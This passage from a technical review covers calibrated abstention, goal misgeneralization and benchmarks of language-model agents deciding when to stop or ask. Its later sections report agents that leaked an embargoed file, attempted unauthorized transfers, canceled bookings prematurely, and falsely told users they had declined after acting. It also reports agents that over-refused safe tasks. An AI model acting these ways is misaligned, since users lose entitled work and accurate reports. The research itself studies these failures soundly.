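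A random score would also have failed this test, because the calibration rule limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions. Singh and colleagues state their theorem for unsafe actions as a share of executed actions, which is a stronger claim than their rule supports. At 78 percent coverage, a limit of 5 percent of all decisions allows up to 6.4 percent of executed actions to be unsafe.

An average over ten tasks can also hide a high unsafe share on one of them. In a larger experiment, the unsafe share for the ketchup task met the target on only 71 percent of splits. With a separate threshold for each task, every task met the target on at least 93 percent of splits, but coverage fell from 80 to 74 percent. This method requires calibration data for every task, so it can't help with a task that nobody anticipated. When the predictor was trained on seven tasks and tested on the other three,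 the median unsafe shares were 5.2, 5.7 and 9.4 percent.

### Language models choosing from a list

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied language models that assign probabilities to a fixed list of options, for instance to route a customer's message to the right department. They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on four tasks and tested them under nine shifts, including new subjects, much longer lists of options and a different mix of correct answers. With three training runs per model, each model had 27 tests. They certified each threshold with Learn-then-Test at 90 percent confidence.

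At a 5 percent target, thresholds certified only on data from the original tasks left almost no coverage under shift, with none for the smaller model and 1.4 percent for the larger. Much of this was due to the small certification set, which held 400 cases, half of the calibration data, so a threshold could pass only if its observed error rate was below about 2 or 3 percent. In five of six runs, the full system also abstained on every input from the original tasks, so its lack of errors at this target is little evidence of how well it handles shift.

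At a 10 percent target the models did answer, with these results:

| Score and calibration data | Coverage under shift, smaller / larger model | Tests above 10% selective error, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest option probability; original and two other tasks | 43% / 56% | 15 / 5 |
| Learned score; original and two other tasks | 38% / 56% | 5 / 3 |
| Learned score; original tasks only | 35% / 61% | 4 / 6 |
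| Learned score; stricter of two separately certified thresholds | 35% / 52% | 3 / 2 |

The learned score combines the highest probability with its lead over the runner-up, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. It ranked errors within each task no better than the highest probability alone. Its advantage probably came from making scores comparable between tasks, since 60 percent confidence means something different with two options than with 77. The rule in the last row had the fewest violations, but Saeed and colleagues found it only while analyzing the results, so it needs a new test.

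On some shifts no threshold would have helped. When the smaller model sorted banking questions into 77 categories or financial tweets into 20, even its most confident 5 percent of answers were wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time. Setting a separate threshold for inputs far from the original data made little difference, and adding an input's distance from that data to the score increased the number of violations.

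In another test, the researchers removed the correct option from the list, so every remaining answer was wrong. The system abstained on only about 40 percent of these questions. The distance detector flagged none of them, because removing the option changed the right response but not the text of the question.

### Familiar states with a changed goal

An agent can similarly stay competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong goal there, a failure called goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Di Langosco et al., 2022) demonstrates this in environments including CoinRun, a video game in which an agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin is always at the far right of the level. When the experimenters move it elsewhere, the agent jumps over it and runs on to the right-hand wall.

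Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether such an agent would ask for help. They let the agent request single actions from an expert that had trained with the coin in random places. Five methods triggered a request when the agent was uncertain about its next action. Two others used Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that measures how far an input lies from the center of the training data. One applied it to the screen image, and the other to the agent's internal representation of that image.

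All seven methods collected more coins than an agent that never asked for help. But over 1,000 levels, asking at random moments did better than all five action-based methods at the same number of requests, and about as well as the anomaly detectors. Agents that relied on uncertainty about their actions mostly asked when they had already reached the wall, long after passing the coin.

Trinh and colleagues set their thresholds at percentiles of the uncertainty scores from training. A threshold that would have triggered requests on 20 percent of training steps also triggered them on about 20 percent of steps in the new levels. By this measure, the scores barely distinguished levels with a misplaced coin from the training levels.

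To find out why, they trained two request policies directly on the new levels. One received the screen as input, and it made requests on 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other received only the agent's internal representation. It made requests on 13.4 percent of steps without the coin and 6.1 percent with it, and tended to make them near ledges, where the coin often was. This suggests that the agent's network had not learned to represent the coin. In training, running right was enough to earn the reward, so the network did not need to track the coin.

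Plaut reports the CoinRun results of a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues, in which asking for help hands control to the expert for the rest of the level. The two best methods were a threshold on the probability of the agent's preferred action and a rule that asks with a fixed probability at every step. The second rule works much like asking after being stuck for a while, because the agent is more likely to have asked the longer it spends in a level. If it asks with a probability of 1 percent per step, it has an 18 percent chance of asking within 20 steps and a 63 percent chance within 100. Deep SVDD and an ensemble of networks did no better than handing randomly chosen levels to the expert from the start.

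Asking for help late works in CoinRun because reaching the wall does no harm. Plaut suggests repeating the experiment with a wrong goal that kills the agent. A rule based on elapsed time would then often trigger too late. Sentinel's progress detector would have the same problem, and a detector of erratic movement would miss an agent that runs smoothly toward the wrong place.

A strict agreement rule would have caught the problem if "reach the coin" and "reach the wall" were both in the version space, because the two goals call for different actions as soon as the agent passes the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines this ambiguity, in which two goals produce the same behavior throughout training and different behavior elsewhere. A trained network follows only one of the two goals. An ensemble may not help, because networks trained in the same way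 can all learn to run right, and their agreement would then look like certainty.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for this kind of decision in a wider range of environments. The agent must learn when to hand over control without any contact with experts during training.

### Repairing a threshold after a shift

The most direct fix is to collect outcomes in the new environment and recalibrate. Saeed and colleagues trained their models further on 300 labeled examples from each new task and certified a new threshold on another 160. For customer requests that might fit none of the offered options, coverage rose from zero to 45 percent for the smaller model and 67 percent for the larger, with selective error below 5 percent for both. Both models still abstained on all the banking questions, and the smaller model's selective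 error on its original tasks was now 11.6 percent, above the 10 percent target.

Builders must first notice that the data has changed. When Saeed and colleagues altered only the mix of correct answers, detectors based on confidence or on the text missed at least 99 percent of the affected streams. Detectors that compared how often the models chose each answer with the usual frequencies caught 95 to 99 percent of them, after about 36 inputs.

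If builders know exactly how the input distribution has changed, they can reweight the old calibration cases. Suppose 10 of the 100 calibration crates were fragile, but half of a new customer's crates are. Each fragile calibration crate then gets a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 5/9, for a total of 100. The unweighted 5 percent rule allowed four calibration failures below the threshold. If the next crate is fragile, the weighted rule allows none, because that crate's own weight of 5 uses up nearly all of the 5.25 that the rule permits. Reweighting keeps the guarantee but considerably reduces coverage.

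It also requires that a crate with given features is as likely to fail as before, so it can't correct for a weaker gripper. Nor can it provide evidence about kinds of input missing from the calibration set. If none of the old crates was fragile, the engineers couldn't estimate how often fragile ones fail by reweighting the data.

Adaptive conformal methods, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, don't require any knowledge of the shift. They adjust the threshold after each outcome. In a version for the lifting robot, $\ell_t$ is 1 if the robot lifts crate $t$ and fails, and 0 otherwise, and the threshold changes according to

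$$\tau_{t+1}=\min\{1,\ \tau_t+\gamma(\varepsilon-\ell_t)\}.$$

Each failure lowers the threshold by $\gamma(1-\varepsilon)$, and every other round raises it by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Since the robot lifts nothing when the threshold is zero or less, the threshold can never fall below $-\gamma$. Adding up the changes over $T$ rounds therefore gives

$$\frac{\text{failures}}{T}\ \le\ \varepsilon+\frac{\tau_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

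With a 5 percent target, $\gamma = 0.01$ and a starting threshold of 0.5, at most 5.5 percent of 10,000 crates end in a failed lift. This holds for any sequence of crates, including one that the robot's own actions produce. The robot needs no labels for the crates it declines, but it must learn immediately whether each lift failed.

But the bound covers only the long-run average. Suppose the threshold has risen to 1 and the network gives every crate in a new shipment a risk score of 0, although every lift will fail. The robot drops 106 crates in a row before the threshold falls below zero. After that it drops about one crate in 20 for as long as the shipment lasts, which is the rate the target permits. The threshold falls only after a failure, so the method is of no use where a single failure is catastrophic.

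### Whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is learnable

The remaining option is to train a detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs and makes the agent abstain on them. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) extend a theory that Fang and others published in 2022. They give a necessary condition for learning such a detector and prove that in several settings no algorithm can learn one. They add that some assumptions behind these proofs may not hold in practice.

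One difficulty is overlap: if old and new customers both send 40-kilogram crates, a detector can't tell them apart by weight alone. Even without overlap, the amount of training data needed may be unknown. Suppose a detector can identify each crate's supplier and flags every supplier that is missing from 5,000 training crates. If the old warehouse has 1,000 equally common suppliers, the detector wrongly flags about 0.7 percent of familiar crates. If it has a million, the detector wrongly flags 99.5 percent. No fixed number of training crates is enough for every possible number of suppliers.

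*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that several negative results become positive if the amount of data required may depend on the problem. In the supplier example, enough crates will eventually suffice for any finite number of suppliers. Builders can't say in advance how many crates they will need, but they can measure the false-alarm rate on held-out crates and stop collecting once it is low enough.

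If the CoinRun agent's internal representation leaves out the coin, a level with the coin in the middle can have the same representation as one with the coin at the end. A detector that relied on this representation couldn't tell those two levels apart, even with more data.

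## How well language-model agents abstain on their own judgment

The CoinRun agent went wrong because its network had apparently never learned to represent the coin. For a language-model agent, which works by writing text and calling software tools, the problem is often explicit in the text it reads, such as a file header that forbids distribution or a user's instruction that contradicts itself. The agent can abstain by declining, asking a question or handing the task to a person. But the same process produces its decision to abstain and the rest of its text, and no theorem bounds how often that decision is wrong.

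### What these agents lack

Goel, Pei and Wang's guarantee for stopping mid-task requires a known class of policies that includes the expert's, along with recordings of the expert in both environments. Nobody can list the policies that fit a language model's training data, and the data are too varied for anyone to say exactly which tasks count as familiar. The agent also has no separate stopping rule whose false abstentions someone could bound.

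A calibrated threshold needs only a fixed score and held-out cases. One possible score is the probability a model assigns to its answer. A model is calibrated if, for example, 80 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 80 percent are correct. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2025), Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh found that models are well calibrated after learning to predict text, but that post-training, the stage that turns them into assistants, breaks this calibration. The probabilities still help to predict which answers are correct.

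Builders can therefore correct for much of the damage by moving the threshold, as they could for the robot that halved every risk. But this result concerns multiple-choice questions. An agent's decision to transfer money may follow pages of reasoning, and the probability of the next word in the transfer command may be a poor indicator of whether the transfer is wise.

Even when they only have to answer questions, models rarely abstain unless someone tells them to. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered questions about images so that the evidence no longer determined an answer. On altered science and engineering questions, GPT-5 abstained 4.9 percent of the time, Qwen 2.5-32B-VL 4.0 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 1.2 percent. A prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers raised these figures to 37, 18 and 42 percent. Adding a second agent to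 check Claude's answers raised its abstention rate from 1.2 to 83 percent, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61 to 38 percent.

### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The agent should act in one task of each pair. In the other, a single change to the instruction, the environment or the tools makes it wrong to act, so the agent should decline or ask. For example, the instruction in one task is to make an archive copy of a single file, and in the paired task it is to permanently delete every file in the folder. The problem is visible from the instruction or the list of tools in 166 pairs, but emerges only when the agent uses a tool in the other 97.

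An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts fails every second task, and one that always abstains fails every first task, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and abstains with probability $p$ passes a pair with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25 percent. Pairing thus has the same purpose as Rivest and Sloan's requirement that a learner be useful as well as reliable.

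For tasks that change something, the score combines a log of the agent's tool calls with a language model's judgment of its final reply. For tasks that only ask for information, the score uses the judgment alone. The model's judgment differed from the majority judgment of three human annotators on four of the 200 replies checked.

| Model | Acts when it should | Abstains when it should | Passes both |
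|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Mean of all 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

The other 12 models were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-OSS 120B, DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5. The developers of the three strongest models in the table have since released successors, so these figures don't describe the best agents now in use.

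Luo, Wen and Wang studied the same problem in *Agentic Abstention* (2026). According to Liu and colleagues, Luo's team made some tasks impossible in existing tests of online shopping, terminal commands and question answering, then measured whether and how quickly agents stopped.

Such tests can estimate a failure rate without assuming a hypothesis class. If an agent abstained correctly on all 263 tasks drawn independently from one source, its builders could be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 1.1 percent of tasks from that source. The bound would not cover other kinds of task, and the builders would have to test the agent again after changing it.

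How well an agent abstains can vary with its setup and from one run to the next. When Liu and colleagues moved Claude Opus 4.7 to a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, its rate of correct abstention rose from 79 to 92 percent and its rate of correct action fell from 76 to 70 percent. The model's hosting service also changed, so the harness may not explain the whole difference. Over three runs with an unchanged setup, GPT-5.5 passed in some runs and failed in others on 16 percent of the tasks that called for abstaining, and Kimi K2.5 did so on 37 percent.

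### Better judgment or a different threshold

Skill at completing tasks did not predict skill at abstaining. Liu and colleagues compared each model's success on the two halves of each pair. The within-model correlation averaged −0.10 and was negative for 15 of the 17 models.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that the two skills are separate. An agent that abstains too readily fails tasks it should do, so a bias toward acting raises one score and lowers the other, whatever the agent's judgment is like. Liu and colleagues therefore also separate the two with a method from signal detection theory. Let $h$ be the rate at which a model abstains when it should, and $f$ the rate at which it abstains when it should act. Its ability to distinguish the two kinds of task is

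$$d'=z(h)-z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A second number measures the model's bias toward acting. In the terms of Chow's rule, a change in bias moves a model along its curve of selective error against coverage, while a higher $d'$ gives it a better curve.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly the same $d'$, at 1.78 and 1.73, but GPT-5.5 was biased toward acting and Claude Opus 4.7 had almost no bias. Across all models, $d'$ ranged from 0.99 for GPT-4o to 2.06 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An unbiased model would handle about 69 percent of each kind of task correctly at the low end of this range and about 85 percent at the high end.

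Liu and colleagues conclude that making models better at tasks will not by itself close the gap. Their data support this for DeepSeek, whose newer model acted more readily but was hardly any better at telling the two kinds of task apart. OpenAI's and Google's models did get better at this, with $d'$ rising from 1.37 to 1.78 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and from 1.49 to 2.06 between Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study can't show whether general ability or training aimed at abstention caused these improvements.

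### Seeing the problem and carrying on

Under Chow's rule, an agent should be more cautious when an error would do more harm. But the agents abstained correctly less often on tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5 percent), than on tasks that only required looking up information (61.8 percent). When instructed to transfer $5 million from a personal checking account, GPT-5.1, GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V4 Pro all tried to send the money. The transfers failed only because the simulated account held $4,825.33.

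For problems that emerge during a task, Liu and colleagues looked for the first tool result that revealed each one. In 74 percent of the failures, the agent received that result but continued. In another 23 percent, no tool result revealed the problem, and in 3 percent the agent acted before it could have seen the problem.

Liu and colleagues interpret the 74 percent mainly as cases where agents noticed a warning but didn't comply with it. Some cases clearly fit this interpretation. GPT-5.4 remarked that a file was confidential and under embargo, then decided to write "an internal-style brief analysis" and revealed the file's contents. In another task, the user told agents not to cancel a trip unless a check of the traveler succeeded, but the checking tool was broken. GPT-5 tried the tool four times and declined to cancel. GPT-5.5 tried it five times, got an error each time and canceled anyway.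 Claude Opus 4.7 canceled without trying the tool, after confirming the traveler's identity from an account record.

But an agent can receive a result and miss what it implies. One task included location data that placed a walker at two points about seven kilometers apart within ten minutes, which implies a speed of 42 kilometers per hour. None of the models whose answers Liu and colleagues reviewed worked this out, and several relied on a verification tool that compared only the times. Better detection could prevent such failures, but it would not have stopped GPT-5.4, which had already identified the embargo.

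### Abstaining too late

In 2.6 percent of the runs where agents should have abstained, they took the forbidden action and then told the user that they had declined or could not proceed. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this more often, in about one in ten such runs when the task involved changing something.

In one task, the user asked an agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the requirements for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models canceled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction, which left the user with no flight. Scoring only the final reply would count this as a correct abstention.

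The agents needed no new information to avoid this, because the contradiction was in the user's instruction. They could have checked every requirement first and canceled the old flight only after securing a new one, as in the customer-records example. Liu and colleagues found few cases where an agent acted before the problem was visible, so the order of steps matters more here than foreseeing surprises.

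In 17.8 percent of the runs, agents took no forbidden action but never told the user that anything was wrong, so the user might assume that the task was complete. Liu and colleagues count these runs as failures. If they had counted them as successes, the best model would have passed about 75 percent of the pairs.

### Telling agents to abstain

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the prompt. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested two versions on 144 tasks with incomplete instructions, using a language model to simulate the tools. One prompt allowed the agent to quit at any time. The other required it to quit if, for instance, it could not rule out negative consequences from any available action or lacked the information to act safely, but prohibited quitting if a safe action remained.

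Another language model scored the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17 and barely changed helpfulness. The requirement to quit raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

In an example from Bonagiri and colleagues, the task was to send a user's entire Bitcoin balance to an address saved in a note, but the note listed two addresses. The agent with permission to quit noticed the ambiguity but guessed that the first address was the main one and sent the money. The agent with the stricter prompt stopped and asked which address to use.

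The overall averages understate the loss of helpfulness among the models that responded most. For the six proprietary models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro), safety rose by 0.64 on average and helpfulness fell by about 0.10. The open models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 3 8B, and Qwen 3 32B with and without reasoning. Most of them rarely quit, and their average helpfulness rose slightly, which offset much of the proprietary models' loss in the overall averages.

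Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, but the model quit 72 percent of the tasks. All 144 tasks had incomplete instructions, so the experiment can't measure how often the same prompt would make an agent quit a task it should finish.

Liu and colleagues' pairs do measure how often agents abstain on tasks they should do. The researchers added a strict instruction to check each request for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools. The share of pairs that Gemini 3 Flash passed rose from 40 to 63 percent, higher than any model's score in the main test, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's share rose from 37 to 58 percent. Claude Opus 4.7's share fell from 59 to 51 percent. With the instruction, it abstained on 93 percent of the tasks that called for it, but also on 41 percent of the tasks it should have done, up from 19 percent. The researchers wrote the instruction with the benchmark's categories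 in mind, so it may work less well on problems that nobody anticipated.

### Checks and tools outside the model

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that training and testing teach agents to act rather than abstain. Many benchmarks check only the final result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that verifies it. Some graders of web agents give zero to both an agent that abstains and one that leaks a user's credit card.

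Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared a cautious prompt with a program that checks each tool call before it runs. The program blocks the call if required information is missing, if it can't confirm the system's current state, or if a separate language model finds that the user hasn't authorized the action. They tested seven models on 120 hazardous and 24 safe scenarios. In each cell below, the first figure is the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent or the program blocked the action, and the second is the share of safe scenarios that the agent completed.

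| Model | No added safeguard | Cautious prompt | External check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68% / 71% | 78% / 79% | 90% / 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69% / 25% | 76% / 4% | 91% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
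| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74% / 54% | 78% / 67% | 88% / 83% |

With the cautious prompt, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 safe scenarios. It and the two Claude models kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The external check blocked more hazardous actions than the prompt did for every model, and allowed more safe actions for every model except Llama.

Like the switch in the Simplex architecture, the program works even when the model is confidently wrong, but nobody has proved that the program keeps the agent within reach of a safe fallback. Its three checks match the three kinds of problem in the test scenarios, so the results probably overstate how well it would handle other kinds. Someone must also specify the requirements for every tool, which Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian consider manageable for a small set of tools but a serious burden for hundreds.

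Agents may also carry on because they have no obvious way to hand over a problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tests this with coding agents, which tended to gather the relevant evidence early and then keep working. Some runs gave them a tool for escalating the problem to a person. For persistent models such as Kimi K2.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the tool reduced the share of runs that reached the 80-step limit by 37 to 73 percentage points. Two newer models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, always stopped before the limit, but they made 10 to 11 further calls after finding the evidence without the tool, compared with about two to four with it.

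The escalation tool changed how the agents acted on the evidence more than how they diagnosed the fault, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that agents often fail to act on what they already know. The tool did not help every model, and the Qwen3-Coder models largely ignored it.

### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. Claude itself classified the agent's reasons for stopping. The most common, at 35 percent of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches. The agent also stopped to clarify vague requests (13 percent), ask for missing credentials or access (12 percent) and get approval before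 acting (11 percent).

A person is often nearby to answer. Half of the agent's turns, the periods it works before stopping, last less than about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September. Experienced users let the agent run without approving each action in over 40 percent of sessions, compared with about 20 percent for new users, but they interrupt it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent.

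Anthropic also sampled nearly a million tool calls by other companies' agents built on its models. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. The low share of irreversible calls is less reassuring for long tasks, because an agent that takes 100 actions would average 0.8 irreversible ones.

Anthropic interprets the questions Claude asks on complex tasks as a sign that the model has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments and that product features may affect how often it asks. The figures cover only the questions Claude asked, so to estimate how often it wrongly carried on, reviewers would have to examine a sample of sessions, including those in which it never stopped, and mark each point where it should have abstained.
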